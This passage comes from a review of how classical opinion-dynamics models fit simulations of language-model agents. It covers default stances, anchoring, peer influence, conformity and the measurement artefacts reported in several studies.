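| Qwen, gun control | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 66% |
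| Qwen, vaccines | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 60% |
| Gemma, climate | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 14% |
| Gemma, gun control | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Gemma, vaccines | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 85% |

The fitted rule predicts that a Llama agent at −1 in a discussion of gun control will move to −0.46 whether its neighbours are all at −1 or all at 1, so the neighbours make practically no difference. For a Qwen agent at −1 discussing vaccines, the rule predicts a move to −0.67 with neighbours at −1 and to −0.33 with neighbours at 1. Half of the Qwen agent's movement in the second case is therefore partner influence.

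Anchoring to the initial stance hardly improved the predictions. Distance weighting reduced the error in the mean by up to 15% on its own, but by at most about 2% once the model included a default stance.

The neighbour weights, which range from almost zero to 0.17, are better evidence of how much the agents influence one another than the largest reductions in error are. Averaging leaves a group's mean unchanged if everyone has equal social power, so a model without a default stance cannot reproduce a large drift in the mean, however strongly the agents influence one another. Including the default stance increased the error in the variance of the stances in all nine cases, by between 6% and 21%.

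Even the neighbour weights depend on how the researchers divided up time. An agent that does not post during a time step keeps its previous score. The fitted self-weights are all between 0.60 and 0.70, which is about what this rule alone would produce if agents posted in only a third of the steps. In that case, the other weights should be about three times as large for the steps in which an agent did post. For Llama on gun control, the default stance would then make up 87% of each new post's stance.

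### Could the default come from the scoring?

Unreliable scores can also create an apparent default, because they regress toward the group's mean. With a retest correlation of 0.8, a researcher would find a default weight of 0.2, similar to several in the table, even if no agent had drifted.

However, noise should have given the initial stance a substantial weight. When true stances are stable, the first score is as informative as the latest one, so a rule using both should weight them equally. With a correlation of 0.8 between scores, each would get 0.44, leaving 0.11 for the group's mean. The anchor weights that Probine and colleagues found never exceed 0.04. Noise also leaves the group's mean where it started, so it cannot explain why the mean moved in these simulations, or why a single default stance per model and topic predicted its path in new runs that began with different mixes of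 stances.

Systematic error in the automatic scores could distort the fitted defaults. When the researchers rated 100 of the Llama agents' climate posts themselves, their ratings correlated only moderately with the automatic scores, which were accurate for strongly agreeing posts but less reliable for sceptical ones. Before an agent's first post, its score came from its instructions. If the scoring program rates a blunt instruction as more extreme than a post expressing the same view, every agent will appear to moderate when it first posts. All nine fitted defaults are on the agreeing side, which might reflect the models' leanings on these topics, a tendency to agree with statements, or an offset in the scores. Probine and colleagues warn that the default term may include effects of the prompts and the measurement. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the default separately.

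### Asking the model on its own

Brockers and colleagues did this for six models and twelve statements, on subjects from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Two agents running on the same model exchanged arguments for five rounds. Each agent could start with any of five stances, and the researchers ran 25 discussions for every combination, so an agent's assigned stance gave no information about its partner's, as with random pairing. They also reduced random measurement error by averaging all five possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of recording a single answer.

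Their formula for an agent's expected change in one round has four parts:

change = interaction strength × (partner's stance − own stance)
+ topic strength × (default stance − own stance)
+ agreement strength × (2 − own stance)
+ anchoring strength × (first speaker's initial stance − own stance).

The last part applies only to the agent that speaks second, and all four strengths can fade as the discussion goes on. The interaction strength is the influence weight w. The topic and agreement parts both pull toward a fixed point, so to tell them apart, the researchers also asked about each statement in negated form. A model that leans toward thinking climate change is important should disagree that it is *not* important, whereas a model that tends to agree with any statement will lean toward "agree" both times. When the researchers applied the formula to artificial data with known strengths,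 it recovered them.

The default stance alone explained more of the changes than any other single part did, in all six models. It also resembled what the models answered when asked without any instructions or discussion. Across models and topics, the two were positively correlated, but the match was sometimes poor, as these examples on the scale from −2 to 2 show:

| Statement | Llama 3.1, asked alone | Llama 3.1, fitted default | Qwen2.5, asked alone | Qwen2.5, fitted default |
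|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is an important issue | 2.00 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| The global distribution of wealth is fair | −1.05 | −1.99 | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| Abortions should be legal | 0.89 | 1.66 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| Social media has a positive impact | 0.78 | −1.93 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Humans possess free will | 0.86 | −1.99 | 1.03 | −0.07 |

For climate change, the independent measurement confirms the fitted default. For social media and free will, a researcher relying on Llama's answer would predict drift in the wrong direction. This may be because the arguments a model produces in a discussion favour a different side from its one-number answer.

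An experiment with a Mixtral model gives more direct evidence that the default comes from training. Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of the model on Telegram messages about climate change, each copy on messages with a different level of agreement. The fitted default was higher for copies trained on messages with more agreement. In a comparison of models whose agents were told to disagree strongly, only the fine-tuned model had a negative default. The others drifted toward the scientific consensus despite the instruction.

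Interaction mattered relatively more in the two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table gives the fitted strengths in the first round, averaged over topics. Only their relative sizes matter here.

| Model | Interaction strength | Topic strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.6 |
| Mixtral | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.6 |
| DolphinMixtral (retrained to remove alignment) | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.4 |
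| GPT-4o-mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2.0 |

These two models have high ratios but the lowest interaction strengths in the table, and Grok's is barely distinguishable from zero. The high ratios therefore do not mean that partners influenced them more. Brockers and colleagues point out that both models changed their stances least overall, so the larger relative role of interaction partly reflects a weak pull from the default. Grok's two agents did not move closer together. The researchers also caution that the two models differ from the others in training and hosting, so capability may not be the reason.

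The tendency to agree varied even more across models. It was nearly as strong as the default in Llama, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and reversed in Qwen. Simulations that use only one wording cannot separate this tendency from the default. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents discuss whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, with half starting at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree". Agents running on Llama 3.2 mostly shifted toward agreement unless the network completely separated the two groups. Symmetric partner influence cannot explain this shift, but the study does not show whether Llama favors this answer or tends to agree in general.

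Agents running on Gemma 3 in the same networks hardly changed their stances unless Cau and colleagues told them how many of their neighbours held each opinion, in which case they leaned toward the local majority. A fitted influence weight for one-to-one arguments would not have captured any of this effect.

### The predicted speed, but a different final stance

Yazici and colleagues tested DeGroot's model more strictly, because they set the weights in advance. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. The researchers instructed "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion 80% of the weight and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. They could therefore calculate the final stance and the speed of convergence without fitting anything.

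Stances converged at close to the predicted speed. In 50 discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of stances fell almost perfectly exponentially, from about 0.4 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 110 discussions in different networks, the time disagreement took to halve closely matched the formula based on the second eigenvalue.

The model did not fit the agents' final stances. Its typical error was 0.32, and it put only 32% of agents in the correct category (for, neutral or against), compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

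The agents were equally likely to start in each category, so the average of 20 initial stances was nearly always close to neutral, and DeGroot's model made almost the same forecast every time. Its low accuracy therefore shows that many groups ended somewhere other than neutral, but not whether different starting points led to different endings.

Another 150 discussions, in which most agents started on the same side, address that question. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that began in favour could end up against it. On veganism, groups that began in favour tended to stay in favour, but groups that began against it could end up in favour. Initial stances still had some effect, but the model's default stance on the topic could override a large majority.

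A shared default stance explains how a group can converge as fast as in the DeGroot model but settle on a different final stance. Suppose Tom, Ines and Noor are agents in the chain from the section on averaging models, with initial stances of 3, 6 and 2. They average as before, but each then moves 5% of the way to a default stance of 2.

| Round | Difference between Tom and Noor, averaging only | Difference, with a default | Group's weighted mean, averaging only | Weighted mean, with a default |
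|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 4 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 4 | 3.55 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 | 2.72 |
| 80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 | 2.03 |

The default pulls all the agents toward the same position, so it hardly affects the differences between them. Each round multiplies those differences by the eigenvalue, as before, and by an additional 0.95. Nothing counteracts the pull on the group's mean, so after 80 rounds its starting value has almost no effect. After five rounds, a researcher would find near-perfect agreement at 3.55 and might well attribute it to averaging. The mean's slow drift in later rounds would reveal the default's influence.

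The discrepancy in speed would be larger in groups that mix more slowly. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, disagreement should halve in 6.6 rounds under averaging alone, but in 4.4 rounds with this default. Comparing halving times in well-connected and poorly connected networks could therefore help estimate the strength of the default.

### When plain averaging fits

DeGroot's model worked much better in a study that tried to remove the default. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, chose a question about a fictional person, "What kind of person is Noah?", on which a model should have no prior view. Five agents started with stances from strongly negative to strongly positive and talked for 20 rounds. In separate runs designed for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the agents could also see their own initial messages throughout.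 These are the sums of squared prediction errors:

| Model the agents ran on | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 1.10 | 1.65 |

DeepSeek's agents followed DeGroot's rule almost exactly, as expected if agents average their views and a default normally interferes. But the test was lenient, because He and colleagues estimated all the weights between the five agents from the same discussion they used to judge the fit. With free weights, DeGroot's model can reproduce any final consensus that lies between the lowest and highest initial stances. If the agents drift toward a positive default, for instance, the model can match that drift by giving more weight to those who started out positive.

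Agreement also makes the later rounds easy to predict. Once all five agents settle on the same stance, every possible set of weights gives a perfect prediction, so a group that agrees after two rounds contributes many rounds with no error. The good fit for DeepSeek shows that its agents did not move together to a new stance after agreeing, but it is weaker evidence of how they came to agree. Yazici and colleagues gave DeGroot's model no such freedom, and it failed to predict the final stance.

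A stronger test would fix the weights through the instructions, as Yazici's team did, and test the same agents on both a fictional person and a familiar issue. If the language model's default stance causes the mismatch, DeGroot's forecast should be accurate for the fictional person but not for the familiar issue.

### Newer models, with and without discussion

Most of these models are older or much smaller than the strongest ones now in use, and a default that dominates an 8-billion-parameter model may be weaker, or different, in a larger one. The most recent test, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), uses newer models and measures the drift separately. Groups of ten agents were assigned a range of stances on subsidies for electric cars and answered six questions in each of 20 rounds. Half of the questions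 favoured subsidies and half opposed them, so a habit of agreeing would cancel out. In a control condition, the agents answered the same questions without writing or reading any messages.

All groups started with a standard deviation of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. It ended at these values:

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
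| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The Claude Opus 5 agents converged as much without discussion as with it, so peer influence is not needed to explain their agreement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents' own drift accounts for a little over half of the fall in the spread of opinions. The GPT-4.1 agents moved apart without discussion, which a single shared default cannot explain, and discussion kept them from doing so. Among the Claude Sonnet 5 agents, discussion preserved disagreement that would otherwise have faded.

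The results changed when the researchers gave the agents firmer commitments to one side. Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents switched sides, and the final standard deviation was 0.18, compared with 0.41 in the control condition. Agents running the same model can therefore converge mainly through their own drift when instructions are loose and mainly through discussion when instructions are firm. A default weight estimated under one set of instructions may not apply under another.

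The best-fitting update rule differed between language models. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, it was the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents stay anchored to their initial stances. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was a pull towards a common default in four of five runs. The anchoring contrasts with what Probine and colleagues found, but the agents in this study saw their own recent stances in every round, which may have encouraged them to stay consistent. Noise in the answers would also look like anchoring, though answers to the six questions agreed well with each other, which limits how much noise there can have been.

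Persuasion researchers need a similar baseline. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had two campaigns send opposing messages to networks of agents, then repeated the simulations without the campaigns. On some claims, drift in the runs without campaigns accounted for a sizeable part of the campaigns' apparent effect. Agents in those runs still read one another's posts, so this baseline combines the model's default stance with peer influence.

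The control condition of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues excludes peer influence, but it also excludes writing messages. An agent that argues its case every round may change its stance because of its own arguments, even if no other agent replies. To separate the effect of reading from that of writing, researchers would need a third condition in which agents write messages that no other agent sees.

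## Language-model agents: distant views, and change without a peer

A shared default stance can explain why agents drift, but it doesn't show whether they give less weight to views further from their own. When Probine and colleagues let influence weaken with distance, their predictions barely improved, but this evidence is indirect because they fitted the weights to whole groups. A more direct test is to record how often an agent accepts a partner's view for each combination of their two stances.

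### Which views agents accept

Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, also used the puzzle of the ship whose parts have all been replaced. An earlier version of the study, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. Each of 140 agents, running on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, held a stance from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). A program repeatedly picked two agents at random. One argued for its view, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, moving one step toward its partner if it accepted.

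With a confidence bound, an agent at 0 would be more likely to accept the view of a partner at 2 than of a partner at 6. The Mistral agents instead accepted a view more often the higher it was on the scale, whatever their own stance, and they seldom accepted even mild disagreement with the statement. The Llama agents accepted nearly every view, and even those that agreed with the statement could accept strong disagreement every time.

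The earlier version described the agents as sycophantic. In the published version, Cau and Pansanella conclude that the agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement", because they favoured views that agreed more with the statement under discussion. Judging by the acceptance rates in the earlier version, this conclusion fits Mistral better than Llama.

Some groups discussed the claim that it was the same ship, and others the claim that it was not. When the initial stances were evenly spread, both kinds of group ended up agreeing with the claim they discussed. This points to a general tendency to agree, which Brockers and colleagues also found by negating statements, rather than a default stance on the topic.

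That tendency can look like persuasion, because an agent drifting up the scale on its own would seem to accept the views of partners above it and reject those of partners below it. To measure the partner's influence, researchers would need agents that answer again without hearing an argument. Researchers also can't test DeGroot averaging with a fixed step, because one step closes all of a one-step gap but only a sixth of a six-step gap.

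In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found another asymmetry. They asked agents yes-or-no questions, such as whether they valued promoting green energy, then told them what percentage of their peers had given the opposite answer and asked again. Turning a yes into a no took a different amount of peer disagreement than turning a no into a yes, so a single influence weight cannot describe both changes.

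### When researchers supply the bound

Some simulations resemble a bounded-confidence model only because the researchers built the bound in. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) had 20 agents discuss free markets and planned economies, and compared each round of updates with the Hegselmann–Krause prediction. Their program removed every post outside the confidence bound before an agent read anything. The agents therefore could not discount distant views themselves, and the comparison tested only whether they could average the remaining posts.

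Llama 2 agents followed the predictions fairly well, missing the predicted stance by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5. They ended up on a different side from the prediction (for, against or neutral) in 9–16% of updates. But the fit depended on how Ju and colleagues asked for the final stance. They originally asked which side a post supported and then how strongly. When they asked directly for a score instead, the share of mismatches rose to 48–58%. They had not changed the instructions for reading posts and updating a view, so the worse fit came from how they measured the stance.

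Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, put the bound in the instructions instead. Groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 claims with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Some agents received an instruction to show confirmation bias. The weak version made them "less likely to believe information that contradicts your beliefs", and the strong version made them "completely dismiss" such information. The stances started with a standard deviation of 1.49 on a scale from −2 to 2. For agents that remembered every message, it ended at these values:

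| Confirmation bias in the instructions | Claim worded falsely | Claim worded truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

Without the instruction, the spread fell by more than half. The strong instruction tells an agent to do roughly what a bounded-confidence model assumes people do, so the disagreement that remains under it shows that GPT-3.5 can follow the instruction. It is not evidence that GPT-3.5 discounts opposing views without being told to, let alone that people do. A researcher could widen or narrow the bound by changing the wording. Such a simulation can still show how a bound would affect a group, but the equations show this more transparently.

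Even the group-level pattern does not quite match the bounded-confidence model. In that model, the members of each camp move closer together, which should reduce the overall spread somewhat. With truthful wording and the strong instruction, the spread stayed at its initial level, so the agents probably held their positions or moved outward instead of merging into camps.

Agents can also split without such an instruction. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 agents chose whom to talk to about party politics, gun control or abortion. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party politics, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion, and most of the others formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions were within a camp.

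When Piao and colleagues replaced the agents' self-chosen network with a random or fixed one, one camp came to dominate. The lasting split therefore seems to depend on agents avoiding their opponents. Deffuant and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that people with distant views may not bother to talk. But their averaging rule does not explain why the centre emptied. It makes the largest concentration of stances grow, and here that was the neutral group. Piao and colleagues found that agents that became more extreme had collected more arguments for their side, as persuasive-arguments theory predicts.

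### Asking again without a peer

Piao and colleagues also paired agents that already agreed with each other. After one exchange, right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. Averaging cannot explain these switches because the paired agents already held the same view. However, the agents had still read a message, so a comparison with a group that never talks would require removing the messages too.

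Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, did this with multiple-choice exam questions. Five GPT-4o agents answered each question separately. Where they disagreed, every agent answered again under three conditions, each time starting from its own first answer: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. The table shows how often agents changed their answer on two question sets, MMLU-Pro (many subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (advanced science).

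| Second attempt | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidered alone | 37.0% | 39.2% |
| Saw other agents' answers | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| Saw answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 51.1% |

The 37% is a share of all 5,200 combinations of agent and question, including those where nothing changed, so it isn't the share of changes that self-reflection caused. A more relevant figure for that share is 55%. Agents that saw the others' answers made 2,436 changes, and in 1,342 of these cases (55%) the same agent had also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same option.

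Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone and then switched to one that another agent had given. This happened in 960 (29%) of the 3,277 cases where the answer had been stable. Some of those switches may still be due to chance, because an agent that repeated its answer once might have changed it on another try. The other agents ran on the same model, so their answers were also the ones an unstable agent was most likely to switch to by itself.

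A further experiment shows more clearly that the agents influenced one another. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it when alone, then showed the agent invented answers from four peers. The agent switched to the correct option 5.6% of the time when none of the peers' answers were correct, and 14.0%, 61.2% and 89.2% of the time when one, two and three were correct. Only the peers' answers differed between the conditions, so the increase is due to partner influence.

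The 37% comes only from questions on which the agents disagreed, so it is not a general rate of instability either. All five agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, so they disagreed only where the model's answers varied from one call to the next. Choosing those questions therefore selects for unstable answers, much as choosing people with extreme scores selects for measurement error. The rate of change also depends on the wording of the instruction. Across all the GPQA-Diamond questions, including those where the agents agreed, 8.8% of answers changed when the instruction was to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when it was to "reconsider". A control condition therefore needs the same wording as the discussion it is meant to match.

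Rates of answer change also differ widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed 48% after seeing other agents' answers. Subtracting its rate without peers from its rate with them would give a negative peer effect, but the other agents' answers may have steadied a very unstable model.

When GPT-4o reconsidered alone, its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. Random changes would have left accuracy the same on average, so the changes were not purely random. On questions with a right answer, part of what looks like learning from others is improvement the model can make by itself.

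### Agreeing without changing an answer

Opinion questions have no correct answer for agents to move toward. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three agents debate 50 political and social questions. Some groups used only versions of GPT-5.6, and others mixed GPT-5.6 with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, Qian instructed the agent to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The agent then reported how far it agreed with the argument it was answering and gave its current answer to the original question.

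The tone had a large effect on stated agreement, but the agents' answers hardly changed. Agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies but only 10–19% of hostile ones. In two-member debates, they chose a different option after 4–5% of turns, and in all groups their last answer matched their first in 92–97% of comparisons. A researcher who inferred stances from how agreeable the messages sounded could therefore report convergence in a group where almost no agent had changed its answer.

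Qian's low rates include changes from any cause, so neither random inconsistency nor partner influence could often have changed which option an agent chose. Smaller shifts did occur after a peer disagreed. Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier position fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's rarely changed. Qian's agents were much more stable than GPT-4o was in Hao's study, but Qian used newer models, did not select questions on which the models disagreed, and recorded their answers during the debate without asking them to reconsider.

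### Weights that change with the question

Even where agents do average, their influence weights may not stay the same. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and tracked the probability each agent gave to every option. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted the discussions well when they estimated its weights separately for each question, but those weights varied widely between questions.

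Some of that variation must be estimation error, because the model has 25 free parameters for five agents and the agents usually agreed by the end. But in discussions they had not used for fitting, Bause and colleagues could explain about 70% of the variance in influence from measures such as an agent's initial confidence and its agreement with the group. An agent's confidence relative to the others was an especially important predictor.

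This is a problem for any model with fixed weights. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1, and the more confident one closes 10% of the gap in each round while the other closes 50%. If each agent is more confident on half the questions, both have an average weight of 0.3.

| Question | Stances after one round | Eventual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at 0 more confident | 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Agent at 1 more confident | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.83 |
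| Prediction with fixed weights of 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.50 |

The gap shrinks to 0.4 in every row, so the fixed weights predict the speed of convergence correctly but the final stance wrongly. Yazici and colleagues found the same mismatch in groups of 20 agents. It could come from a default stance, from shifting confidence, or from both together, if agents argue more confidently for the side their model favours.

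In a DeGroot model with equal weights, each additional dissenting peer has the same effect. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents hardly responded until dissent reached a threshold, then switched abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini switched when a minority did. Part of this abruptness may come from the yes-or-no format, which hides any gradual change in how sure an agent is.

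Averaging is harder to refute when the weights can vary, but it still keeps a group within the range of its initial stances. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some model families, the probability agents gave to the correct answer left that range. Those agents must have been responding to something other than one another's initial views.

Researchers can keep the weights fixed by using a formula instead of the language model to update each agent's stance. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), stances are stored and updated this way, and the model only writes messages and scores the ones it reads. When some of the 20 agents were stubborn, the agents' final stances closely matched the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction.

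When all the agents were easy to influence, they reached agreement, but not always at the initial mean of 0.50 (on a scale from 0 to 1), as averaging predicts. Agents using GPT-5.4 agreed at 0.50, those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.15, and those using Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Akbar and colleagues attribute the shift to small distortions that accumulated with every message as the models put stances into words and read them back. In an ordinary simulation, a researcher would probably have attributed Llama's drift to a default stance on the topic, but this topic was fictional and the formula contained no shared default.
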